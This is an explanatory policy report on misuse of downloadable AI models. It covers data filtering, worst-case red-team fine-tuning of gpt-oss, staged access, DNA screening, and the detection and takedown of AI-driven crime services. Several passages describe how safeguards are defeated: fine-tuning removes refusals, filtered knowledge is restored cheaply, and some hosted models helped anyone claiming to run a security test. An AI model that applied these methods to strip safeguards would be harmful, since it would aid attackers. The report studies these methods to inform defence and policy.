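Refusal training teaches a model not to share the dangerous knowledge it has, while filtering the training data is meant to keep the model from learning that knowledge.

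In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. They wanted the models to know ordinary biology but not the parts most relevant to biological weapons. As a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they used a public set of exam questions on subjects such as virology.

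A simple program flagged every document that contained at least two words from a blocklist. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. In a less strict version, a small AI model checked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering increased the computing needed for training by less than 1 per cent.

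The filtered models did no better than chance on a version of the exam that stopped them from comparing the possible answers, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant scientific text to see whether the knowledge would return. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of such fine-tuning, but the filtering withstood up to 10,000. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back, so people who adapt a filtered model for ordinary work are unlikely to restore it by accident.

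However, 10,000 steps do not cost much. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one of these fine-tuning runs would cost about $50. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect getting the text to be the bigger obstacle, because other researchers spent more than $200,000 making the dataset and exam questions. Filtering should therefore work best when the dangerous text is rare or takes an expert to recognise.

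Maiwald and colleagues studied a case in which the missing data is easy to get. Their models learn from protein sequences instead of sentences, and biologists use such models to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. They removed all viral proteins from the training data. The models then did worse on tasks involving viral proteins, with a larger drop in bigger models, and did about as well as before on other tasks. But most of the relevant sequences are public, and fine-tuning on them restored almost all the lost performance for less than $80 of computing. The cost rose with model size, so it might become a real obstacle for models much larger than the biggest one tested, which had 3 billion parameters.

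They conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the data. Data controls look more promising because of one of their results. When they removed only some families of viruses from the training data, the models did worse on those families and hardly changed on the rest. A government could therefore restrict a few datasets without harming most biological research, much as a precursor law restricts a few chemicals, but it would have to do so before the data became public.

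A user can also give a filtered model the missing knowledge without training it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summary. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of harmful topics, mostly prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied documents.

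The researchers point out that a person who can search for the right paper could also read it, so the model may not add much. That is a fair point when a single paper has a clear answer. It is less reassuring when an agent can search hundreds of papers and work out how they fit together, which a novice often can't do.

Other researchers have tried to make filtering harder to undo. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words rather than whole documents, because unwanted words often appear in otherwise useful text. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also trained their models to be bad at the unwanted subject, using medicine as a harmless example. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made them worse at predicting medical text.

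In the largest model tested, which had about a billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to restore the model's medical ability. After filtering of whole documents, the attacker needed only 0.10 million tokens, and after filtering of individual words, 0.23 million. The improvement over document filtering was about twentyfold, compared with threefold in the smallest model, so it may keep growing with size. But 2.09 million tokens is still only about 0.01 per cent of the text that the model learned from. The method also made the model somewhat worse at biology, which overlaps with medicine.

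Filtering training data does not suit every harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that it seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. According to Casper and colleagues, nobody knows how well it can remove harmful abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as attacking computers is to defending them. A model that had never read about attacks would be a poor assistant for a security team. Offenders who make sexual abuse imagery, now most commonly with altered open-weight image models, already have the data that filtering would remove.

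### OpenAI's worst-case test of its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as it could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the assumed attacker, who has strong technical skills and millions of dollars to spend on computing, and can collect specialised data, but can't train a comparable model from scratch. The researchers first trained a copy of the model to stop refusing. They then trained copies to be as good as possible at biology or hacking.

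OpenAI researchers gave gpt-oss a web browser and trained it on expert material in biology. They compared it with o3, which OpenAI hosts and had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. A model reaches that level in biology if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. In further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the two were about equal. The altered model was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

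The hacking results were less worrying. The team trained the model on 264 practice challenges, but its improvement on harder ones was small enough to be due to chance. On simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints. Most failures had little to do with hacking knowledge. For example, the model wasted time on slow commands or gave up too early on promising ideas. These results are out of date for open-weight models, since GLM-5.3 completed several multi-stage attacks a year later.

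OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions OpenAI considered in deciding whether to release the models. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach the High capability level. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that it had not reached that level in testing. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. On most tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well.

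This was a much better basis for a decision than the unaltered model's refusal rate, since refusals are the first thing an attacker would remove. The study probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what was already available, because OpenAI did not fine-tune the competing models in the same way. But it may understate the worst case, because the team did not train the model on the hazardous documents it had filtered out, and an attacker might find them.

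Wallace and colleagues also raise a problem with the second question. Each company can say that its model is only slightly more capable than the last one released, but a series of such releases can make a dangerous ability public. They recommend that developers consider the total risk as well as the increase from each release.

The study also provides evidence against light data filtering. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets, a cut it did not make for its hosted model o4-mini. Even so, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. This differs from the Deep Ignorance result, perhaps because O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything their blocklist flagged, whereas halving a dataset still leaves plenty to learn from.

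Also in August 2025, safeguards researchers at the UK AI Security Institute rated the measures available for open-weight models. They ranked curating the training data to reduce the risk and full-access audits to measure it among the most important. In a full-access audit, the auditors get the model's weights and can test what a modified version could do. The researchers also saw value in staged release, checks on customers, good documentation, and halting downloads of a model that turns out to be dangerous. They had less confidence in fine-tuning meant to make a model resist tampering, because attackers could undo it within minutes.

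They called these ratings best guesses, and later evidence supports the audits more than the filtering. Maiwald and colleagues showed how few resources it can take to reverse a filter, which a developer would discover before release through a full-access audit. But an audit doesn't protect anyone if the developer publishes the weights anyway.

### Who decides to publish?

The developer usually decides alone whether to release a model's weights. Tse and colleagues propose that developers sort their models into three zones, publishing green models with ordinary precautions, releasing yellow ones in stages or only to approved users, and holding back red ones. They argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because it should be judged by the most a skilled attacker could get out of it.

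Z.ai helped to write this framework, and its release of GLM-5.3 shows how it might work. The company introduced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because the model's hacking ability had developed faster than expected, according to the German AI site KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The model scored 54.4 on one test of exploiting software flaws, up from its predecessor's 24.4. Selected security partners tested it first, and other customers then got access through Z.ai's hosted service. The company published the weights on 28 August, after what IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) describes as two extra weeks of safety assessment.

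A researcher at Concordia AI said that, as far as they knew, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes this as a sign of growing sophistication. Concordia wrote the framework with Z.ai, so it isn't a neutral judge. The delay was still better than none, because it gave the partners some time to look for flaws. But the published model attempted every attack in Irregular's tests, so the extra assessment did not produce working safeguards.

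The licence also does little to stop criminal gangs, which would not ask for one. According to IT之家, it requires a security review only from organisations that have annual revenue above $10 billion and want to offer the model as a service.

A cautious developer also controls only its own models, and another company can publish a similar one with very little testing. Özcan and colleagues therefore want common standards that would require developers to show that a model is safe enough before opening it further.

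### Staged access and distillation

A company can give different customers different versions of a model instead of making one yes-or-no decision for everyone. Anthropic did this in November 2026 when it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which it says are the same underlying model. Fable is open to the public and has strong safeguards on hacking and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

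This is close to the European licensing of chemicals, which lets the public buy weak solutions but limits strong ones to approved buyers. It is likely to have the same weaknesses. Some attackers in Europe got restricted chemicals by pretending to be professionals, and somebody could similarly set up a security company to get access. An honest researcher without an employer may find it harder to qualify than a well-prepared impostor. Unlike a chemical supplier, Anthropic can withdraw access after the sale, because both models are hosted.

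Rivals may also be able to copy some of a hosted model's abilities without access to its weights, through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. The Next Web reported that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this to American models on an "industrial scale". They included DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, which all publish open-weight models. If the agencies are right, some abilities that American companies offer only through hosted services end up in files anyone can download.

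In talks that July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a Reuters report from November. Developers everywhere do use it to make cheaper models, and it isn't illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one of several reasons.

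Distillation probably weakens staged access less than it weakens the general lead of hosted models. A company that copies Fable can learn only from the answers Fable gives, and Fable's safeguards should block many of the most dangerous ones. But skill at programming carries over to hacking, and no provider can withhold programming skill from its customers and stay in business.

### What withholding a model costs

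The case for publishing weights is strong, even though some people misuse them. Researchers often need the weights to understand how a model works internally. Outsiders can check a developer's claims about an open-weight model, look for biases and flaws, and rehearse attacks with the same tools that attackers have. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek's R1 allowed independent safety research on a model near the frontier. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models so that others could study and attack them.

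Openness also affects who has power over the technology. When only a few companies have the best models, they decide which hospitals, security teams and countries can use them, and they can change the terms or withdraw the service. An organisation that holds a model's weights can keep using it whatever the developer or the developer's government decides. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before, and reported a surge in contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America (cited in Özcan et al.).

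Defenders also benefit from open-weight models. They can run them on their own systems during a break-in, and they don't all depend on one provider that might fail or refuse. Tse and colleagues note that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that such benefits may outweigh the added risk of open release.

The benefits of releasing a model's weights probably outweigh the harms for most models. An open-weight model that does only what earlier ones could do gives attackers very little, and it gives everyone else a cheaper or better tool. The case for release is weaker for the first open-weight model with a serious new ability to cause harm, because withholding it might give defenders several more months. The case is weakest for a model altered specifically to make abuse imagery, because it has no lawful users.

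### Hosting sites, rented computers, plug-ins and payments

Tse and colleagues regard the sites that distribute and run models as the main remaining place for controls once a developer has published the weights. Hugging Face alone hosts more than 200,000 models that generate text. Such a site can remove a model, ask who is requesting it, or require its author to describe the risks. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and a hosting site could make many of these harder to find.

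Users often upload modified copies of AI models without the original's restrictions. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people, partly because of pressure from payment companies. Two months later 404 Media, a technology news site, found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, so the ban moved many of them instead of removing them. It may still have reduced casual use, as happens when a shop stops selling a chemical, but the 404 Media report does not show by how much.

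Removing altered models also affects people with good reasons to use them. A novelist may want a model that will write a murder scene, and safety researchers need models that don't refuse requests to measure what a model can do. Tech Against Terrorism used two such models in its benchmark. A hosting site can't use the model file to distinguish these users from people who would misuse the models.

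Cloud companies have more influence over the largest models. KIberblick puts the minimum for running GLM-5.3 at 217 GB, many times the memory of an ordinary laptop, so most people would have to rent a computer to run it. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report those who train very large models with potential for misuse. The proposed rule could help identify a government or company building a new frontier model, but it would not reveal someone who spent $50 or $80 undoing a filter, because a job that small looks like thousands of student projects. An attacker could also rent from a company in another country, use a stolen account or settle for a smaller model.

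Plug-in registries are the least effective place to restrict attackers. They list add-ons that let an agent read email, search a database or control another program. In February 2026 the security firm Koi Security examined 2,857 plug-ins on ClawHub, a registry for the agent OpenClaw, and found 341 malicious ones. Removing malicious plug-ins protects people who would have installed them, but it does little to stop an attacker from assembling an agent, because the attacker mostly wants ordinary plug-ins and a capable model can write any that are missing.

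Payment companies can close down a business that sells access to abuse tools, since a subscription service needs a way to collect money. They have much less effect on free software, and sellers could avoid them by taking cryptocurrency, as ransomware gangs already do. Banks and card companies also tend to avoid whole categories of customer they consider risky, so lawful sellers of adult material or security tools can lose their accounts too. The pressure on Civitai shows that a payment company, though unelected, can change a site's rules faster than most legislatures could.

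### Checking orders for DNA

Someone planning a biological attack might order custom-made DNA from a company. The company can compare the ordered sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check whether the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA.

Rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA are weaker than they could be. An American framework issued in 2024 told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen their orders, but it did not bind other buyers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. British guidance from 2024 is voluntary, and the European Commission proposed binding rules only in December 2025. An attacker may therefore be able to find a supplier that does not screen orders. The EU had the same problem with explosives precursors when some member countries banned chemicals that others still allowed to be sold.

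Screening against a list has the same flaw as listing chemicals one by one. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues used AI to redesign harmful proteins on a computer, and screening software missed many of the new versions (*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, 2025). After its makers improved it, the software caught most of the redesigned proteins. The researchers did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have worked. But the result suggests that screening has to check what a sequence could do as well as what it resembles.

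Lawful laboratories lose some time and may have to explain unpublished work to a supplier. This is a light burden compared with losing access to a model, because most orders have nothing to do with a dangerous organism and suppliers can fill them without delay.

### Naming a model, an ability or a point of sale

The history of explosive precursors suggests that a rule about one product is the easiest to avoid, although it is also the easiest to write. The American proposal of 2011 would have covered only one of the National Academies' 28 chemicals. A rule that named GLM-5.3 would be even weaker, because anyone could upload the model again under a different name, and the rule would not have covered Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI released less than three months later.

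The EU's AI Act is broader. It exempts models under free and open-source licences from most duties unless they pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Under the code of practice that accompanies the Act, developers of systemic-risk models evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. De Gregorio explains that the rules apply even to a foreign developer that makes a model available in the EU by publishing it on Hugging Face. A company that substantially modifies a model can also become responsible for it.

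These duties do not ban open release. For open-weight models, the code of practice emphasises safeguards and documentation before release more than monitoring afterwards. De Gregorio also criticises the exemption because the term "open-source" is unclear. A strict reading would exclude most developers, because they do not publish their training data, while a loose one could exempt risky models that fall below the threshold.

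A threshold based on computing power is easy to check, but it can catch a large, harmless model and miss a small one that is very good at hacking. De Gregorio would rather have governments regulate specific abilities, such as repeatedly writing working attacks on critical flaws. This is like covering all 28 chemicals at once, because it applies to future models as well as current ones. But it depends on tests that developers can't easily cheat, and on someone outside the company having the right to run them.

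A tool with only one purpose is easier to restrict by law. The British government's 2025 Crime and Policing Bill proposed up to five years in prison for possessing, making or distributing an AI tool made or adapted to produce sexual abuse images of children. The offence would apply regardless of the model's name or size, and it would not cover general image models. It resembles the proposed EU ban on designer drug precursors. The police would still have to find the tool, which may be on a private computer.

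A rule at the point of sale avoids most of these problems when the attacker has to buy something, because the seller does not need to know which model the customer used or how it was trained. Screening DNA orders is therefore the closest match to the German shop's report of a suspicious purchase in 2015, and the control most likely to remain useful as models improve. Point-of-sale rules are of little use against abuse imagery or hacking, which may not require such a purchase.

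## Can misuse of downloadable AI be detected and its operators stopped?

Investigators can sometimes catch people who use downloaded AI to rob or spy on others, because a break-in leaves traces on the victim's network and a criminal business needs customers, servers and a way to get paid. They have little chance of noticing someone who runs a model alone and shares nothing. Companies and police have shut down several services that sold criminals AI tools or stolen access to AI, but taking free software off the internet has achieved much less.

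### Where traces remain

The provider of a hosted model can look for patterns of misuse across accounts and close accounts that break its rules. As De Gregorio points out, neither measure works once people can run a model themselves. Investigators then need other sources of evidence.

| Trace | Who can see it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic on the victim's network | The victim and its security company | Authorised security tests look similar |
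| Rented servers | The hosting company, and researchers who scan the internet | Addresses change hands, and researchers run the same software |
| Purchases and payments | Sellers, banks and cryptocurrency exchanges | A free model requires no payment |
| Advertisements for criminal tools | Anyone who finds the channel | They reveal the seller more often than the buyers |
| Seized devices | The police | The police first need a reason to search |

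The victim's network is the best place to look for a break-in, since the attacker has to go there whatever model they use. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes the traces left by ARTEX, the free agent framework behind the attacks on Microsoft 365 accounts. ARTEX produces a lot of conspicuous traffic, and in one instance it listed more than 110,000 entries in a victim's directory of users and computers.

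A later notice, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), adds that AI agents quickly revise failed requests and try passwords they have just discovered. ARTEX attackers may also create accounts within seconds. Some of their traffic includes the word "artex", although they can change that.

Defenders can't tell from these signs which model the attacker used, but they don't need to. CISA, the American agency that helps protect civilian networks, said in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that such software makes attacks faster and more numerous without changing the techniques or the flaws they exploit. Alarms designed to catch human hackers should therefore still work, but defenders have to respond quickly because an ARTEX attack can succeed within hours.

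Attackers can also leave their own control panels visible on the internet. Lake's *ARTEX* (2026) reported 1,465 machines with exposed ARTEX panels in early November. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports 8,427 internet addresses. The two figures may be compatible, because the larger one covers almost six months and one machine can have several addresses in that time.

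Some of these panels belonged to researchers and to "red teams", the specialists whom companies pay to attack their systems as a test, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that at least a tenth of the exposed installations appeared alongside other malicious tools. This is only modest evidence of misuse, because red teams use many of the same tools. Researchers had better evidence against the extortion group WhiteArmor, which ran ARTEX on the same rented infrastructure as its original public website, according to BushidoToken's *Top Ransomware Gangs & AI Pentesting Tools* (2026).

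Installations that attackers controlled also provided some of the missing evidence about which models criminals use. The FBI reports that Chinese models were the most common, above all DeepSeek's Flash family, which was cheap and capable and apparently helped anyone who described the work as a security test. ARTEX has no model of its own and connects to outside providers, so many of these attackers probably sent their requests to an online service that could have recorded them, even if the model was open-weight.

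Someone who makes abuse imagery at home may leave none of these traces. Police may find the model and the images on a seized computer, but they first need some other lead to that computer, such as Instagram's report in the Wisconsin case.

### Why an accurate monitor can be wrong about almost everyone it flags

Even where a provider can watch every user, serious misuse is so rare that false alarms can far outnumber real cases. Suppose, for illustration, that a hosted model has 10 million users, 10 of them malicious, and that a monitor catches 99 per cent of the malicious users and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. It would catch about 10 malicious users and wrongly flag about 10,000 others.

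- Malicious users flagged: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9, or about 10.
- Innocent users flagged: 9,999,990 × 0.001, or about 10,000.
- Chance that a flagged user is malicious: 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 10,000), or about 0.1 per cent.

The monitor is rarely wrong about any one user, but innocent users outnumber malicious ones by a million to one. Catching all ten malicious users instead of 99 per cent of them would hardly change the share of alarms that are correct. That share would rise if the monitor had a lower rate of false alarms or looked for a more common kind of misuse. If 10,000 of the 10 million users were running scams, the same monitor would flag 9,900 of them and 9,990 innocent people, so about half of its alarms would be correct.

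A second signal, such as a victim's complaint or a payment to someone who sells stolen passwords, can narrow the search considerably. Suppose investigators find it for 90 per cent of the malicious users and 1 per cent of the innocent ones. Of the flagged accounts, about nine malicious and 100 innocent ones would show both signals. The chance that a given suspect is malicious would rise from one in 1,000 to one in 12, but investigators would miss one more real case.

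This calculation assumes that innocent users who trigger the first signal are no more likely than other innocent users to trigger the second. That is not true of security testers, who ask models about break-ins and also run hacking tools on rented servers. If half of the innocent users flagged by the first signal also triggered the second, 5,000 of them would remain under suspicion. Similarly, the FBI advises defenders to look for other evidence before blocking the internet addresses in its December notice, because cloud companies reassign addresses and one that an attacker once used may now belong to somebody harmless.

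The harm from a false alarm depends on the response to it. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each of the 10,000 accounts, the work would take about 1,700 hours, roughly a working year for one person. A large AI company could pay for that, but it would be absurd for police to question 10,000 people to find ten.

### Who would report a suspicious user?

The provider of a hosted model is the nearest counterpart to the German shop that reported a suspicious purchase, because it sees both the customer and the requests. The operator of a site that gives away model weights sees only downloads, and a cloud company knows who rents a computer but usually not what the customer does with it.

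Most existing reporting duties cover something narrower than suspicious use of AI. American law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material that they discover, but does not require them to search for it. In many countries, banks and cryptocurrency exchanges must report suspicious transactions. This duty is the closest match to the shop's because it applies before anyone has proved a crime, but it does not extend to how customers use AI models.

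The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, which it defines by the harm they cause, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Alarming questions from a customer would not count on their own, and the developer of an open-weight model may never learn of an incident.

Much of the useful information sharing in 2026 has been voluntary. Microsoft told London's Metropolitan Police in August about EvilTokens, a phishing service with AI tools, and the police arrested two men in September, according to *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026). The FBI's alerts gave defenders technical signs to look for, and Canada's cyber security centre contributed to the CISA alert. Collections such as the non-profit AI Incident Database rely largely on news reports, so they are better for studying past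 harm than for warning potential victims.

Government warnings about ARTEX came late. The FBI says criminals were using it by August, but published its first alert on 13 November, five weeks after the developer withdrew the code because of the abuse. CISA said it had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. ThreatRoundup notes that the FBI's December notice named no victims and gave no count. The warnings help defenders recognise an attack, but outsiders can't use them to tell whether attacks are becoming more common or which defences work.

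De Gregorio wants countries and companies to share intelligence on AI-driven attacks quickly, through bodies such as CISA and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. That seems sensible for technical signs of an attack, which contain little personal information. Sharing the names of suspicious customers would be much riskier, because one company's false alarm could get an innocent person banned by the others too.

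### What happened after the takedowns

Criminal businesses leave many traces, as the phishing service EvilTokens shows. Its operators charged $1,500 to join and $500 a month. They advertised on Telegram with a shop run by a bot, video tutorials and a referral scheme that paid in cryptocurrency, according to IntelFusions' *Microsoft disrupts AI phishing kit that hit 12,000 inboxes* (2026). The service tricked people into approving a criminal's login on a genuine Microsoft page, so the criminal never needed their password. Its AI tools then searched the stolen mailbox for invoices and for employees who could move money.

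EvilTokens, which drew on several companies' AI models, broke into more than 12,000 mailboxes at over 10,000 organisations between its launch in February 2026 and its takedown in September. Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a security group for the health sector, obtained an American court order. Microsoft seized 50 websites and disabled another 150 domains, working with dozens of companies. Greig reports that these included the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency payments. OpenAI also helped. Two men were arrested, and both were out on bail later in September.

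Two months later, Antipov (2026) reported in *Эксперт ARKTIS* that the security company VMRay still saw some activity. The article describes this activity as residual, despite its headline that EvilTokens "continues to attack". The takedown probably reduced the service sharply without ending it, though it is hard to be sure without counts from before and after.

An earlier case involved stolen access to hosted models. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group the company calls Storm-2139. Some members created the tools, others adapted and sold them, and buyers used them to make sexual images of celebrities and other forbidden content. The group got in with login details that Microsoft's customers had accidentally exposed. Stolen logins are a weakness in any system that relies on knowing the customer, because the account belongs to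 somebody innocent.

Microsoft sued in December 2024, and a court let it seize a website the group used. When the court papers became public the next month, some members turned on one another and others published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, according to The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme*. The quarrels suggest that a lawsuit can damage trust among a group's members as well as the group's servers. Microsoft said it was preparing to refer people to prosecutors, but its summary of its cases, *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, mentions no arrests in this one.

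The same summary does record punishments in a related trade, the sale of phishing kits. Microsoft and its partners seized 240 domains from one selling group in November 2024, and in February 2026 an Egyptian court sentenced members of that group to two to three years in prison. In September 2025, Microsoft seized 338 domains from another seller, RaccoonO365, which had added an AI service to its kit. Investigations led to arrests in Nigeria that December.

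In October 2026 the FBI and French authorities also seized two websites that carried child sexual abuse material and AI deepfakes, and arrested a 25-year-old suspected administrator (Johnson, 2026, *FBI, French authorities seize deepfake CSAM-for-sale websites*). Investigators were able to find the sites, which would not have been true of a collection kept on a private computer.

Only one of these cases has a measured effect. Storm-1152, a group in Vietnam, created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts and sold them to other criminals. When Microsoft seized its websites in December 2023, sign-up traffic fell by about 60 per cent, according to Microsoft. The group then tried to rebuild, and Microsoft filed a second lawsuit in July 2024. Microsoft was assessing its own action, and the figure covers only its own services. Storm-1152's customers may have bought accounts elsewhere.

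ARTEX turned out very differently. Its developer, whom the press has identified as a Chinese security engineer, said that it was meant for authorised tests and denied responsibility for crimes (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). The developer removed the code from GitHub on 8 October. Of the 8,427 addresses in the Hacker News count, 7,596, or 90 per cent, first appeared after that date. The removal did not necessarily cause this growth, since news of the attacks may have attracted researchers as well as criminals. But it did not stop the growth, because other people had copies and modified versions, and a paid edition was also available.

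EvilTokens' customers depended on servers that a court could seize, while each ARTEX user had a separate copy. Hosted and open-weight models differ in the same way. Microsoft has faced this problem before with Cobalt Strike, a commercial security-testing program that criminals pirate. In 2023 it obtained a court order against servers hosting old pirated versions, and it has had to keep finding and disrupting new ones. This work has no obvious end, but it can still make attacks harder to carry out.

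### Which people are hard to replace?

Skilled bomb-makers may have been hard for the IRA to replace. AI misuse has specialists too, but the people who build the tools matter less once the tools are public. Existing copies of ARTEX would keep working even if its developer disappeared. Building a new tool is also getting easier. Investigators found that EvilTokens' operators had largely "vibe coded" the platform, meaning that AI had written much of the software.

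The most experienced hackers may not be the right people to target either. BushidoToken, who tracks ransomware daily, finds that weaker and newer groups are experimenting with agent tools, while affiliates of leading groups such as Akira, Qilin and Rhysida are "conspicuously absent". If this is right, arresting a leading gang would still prevent a lot of crime, but it would do little about the newcomers whom AI has made more capable. The observation comes from one analyst, and skilled groups may be better at hiding what they use.

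Some newcomers work alone. In Japan, a 15-year-old faces charges over an attack on the film company Bandai Namco Filmworks that deleted more than 46,000 accounts. IBTimes UK's *How a 15-Year-Old Used ChatGPT to Wipe 46,812 Accounts* (2026) reports that the teenager allegedly developed the software with ChatGPT. Attacking the network makes little sense in a case like this, where the chatbot provider's and the victim's records are likely to matter most.

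People who run a continuing service for other criminals are better candidates for scarce roles. Sellers of stolen access need a fresh supply of working logins. "Bulletproof" hosting companies, which tolerate criminal customers, need equipment and connections to the rest of the internet. Money launderers need ways to turn cryptocurrency into spendable money. These services are harder to copy than a file, and each one may support many attackers.

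Police already target services that cybercriminals rely on. In June 2026, the FBI, Europol and others seized the website of AudiA6, which laundered cryptocurrency for ransomware gangs, and arrested suspects (Palmer, 2026, *Ransomware Crypto Laundering Platform Taken Out by FBI and Europol*). In October, an FBI-led operation shut down Virtualine, a hosting service used by several illegal forums (Fadilpašić, 2026, *FBI leads action to shut down Virtualine bulletproof service*). Neither was specifically an AI case, but part of the appeal of such operations is that they affect criminals whichever AI model they use.

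It is still uncertain whether these people are scarce. Storm-1152 tried to come back within months, and its customers may have had other suppliers. The number of seized domains doesn't show what those customers did next. The best test would be to follow the customers of a service that was shut down and measure how long they took to find a new one, how much more they paid and how many gave up.

### The privacy cost of looking

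Most people an AI company monitors have done nothing wrong. They may have asked a chatbot about an illness, a divorce or a crime committed against them. In the illustrative example, staff would read the conversations of about 10,000 innocent people to find ten malicious users. If the company gave all their names to the police, some of the innocent people could lose a job or a visa because of a novel they were writing.

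A monitoring system may also expand beyond its original purpose, as JIEDDO's intelligence work did when its analysts began researching American companies. An AI company's records would tempt investigators even more, because the records contain people's private questions in their own words.

Özcan and colleagues argue that even well-intentioned openness can undermine safety if nobody can monitor misuse and respond to it. That is true, but there are ways to monitor misuse without reading everyone's conversations, and the benefits of reading them are uncertain. The hacker in Addis Ababa, for example, set off very few alarms. Careful criminals can also move to private models, so a larger proportion of the people still being monitored would be innocent. But some criminals stay on hosted services despite the monitoring, because they are careless or want the best model.

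The case for looking for misuse is strongest where it intrudes least on privacy. A company that watches its own network mostly sees its own traffic, though it should tell its employees that it is watching. Researchers who count exposed control panels or read public advertisements learn little about anyone's private life. Searching home computers for downloaded models would be the worst option, because millions of people have the same files for lawful reasons and a determined offender could hide them.

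Monitoring a hosted model falls in between. Automated checks for a few grave harms are reasonable if a person reviews each alarm and the company deletes the records of people it clears. The company should also have a second, independent piece of evidence before it gives the police a name, unless somebody appears to be in immediate danger.

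## When the tools cannot be withheld, can targets be protected in time?

Defenders usually get a few months between a leading hosted model gaining a dangerous ability and an open-weight model matching it. That is long enough to fix a lot of software, but too short to rebuild a hospital's network or develop a vaccine. In 2026 software makers fixed flaws at a record rate, but Britain's cyber agency still saw AI-assisted attacks rise in the autumn. The attackers used weaknesses that defenders already knew about.

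### Buying time instead of keeping a secret

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls this interval an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She argues that the best model costs more to train each year, so a government that only wants to track the leaders can watch the few companies with enormous computing clusters. But once somebody has achieved a particular ability, the cost of reproducing it falls fast. A task that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

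Misuse depends on particular AI abilities, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. A government that tried to keep such an ability from everybody forever would have to watch more and more people as the ability came to require less hardware. Toner expects such a policy to be ineffective and oppressive. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, even nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and some military confrontation.

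Toner still wants companies to hold back new abilities for a while, because the delay gives everyone else time to prepare. Better forecasting also helps, since defenders can start preparing before the ability exists. The time they can use is the lag between an ability appearing in hosted models and in open-weight models, plus any advance warning, minus the time they take to start. If they do nothing, the delay only postpones the same attacks.

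Some people reply that defenders can rely on always having better models than attackers. Toner thinks this will work in some cases, but she also wants preparations that don't depend on AI, such as plans for recovering from a major attack.

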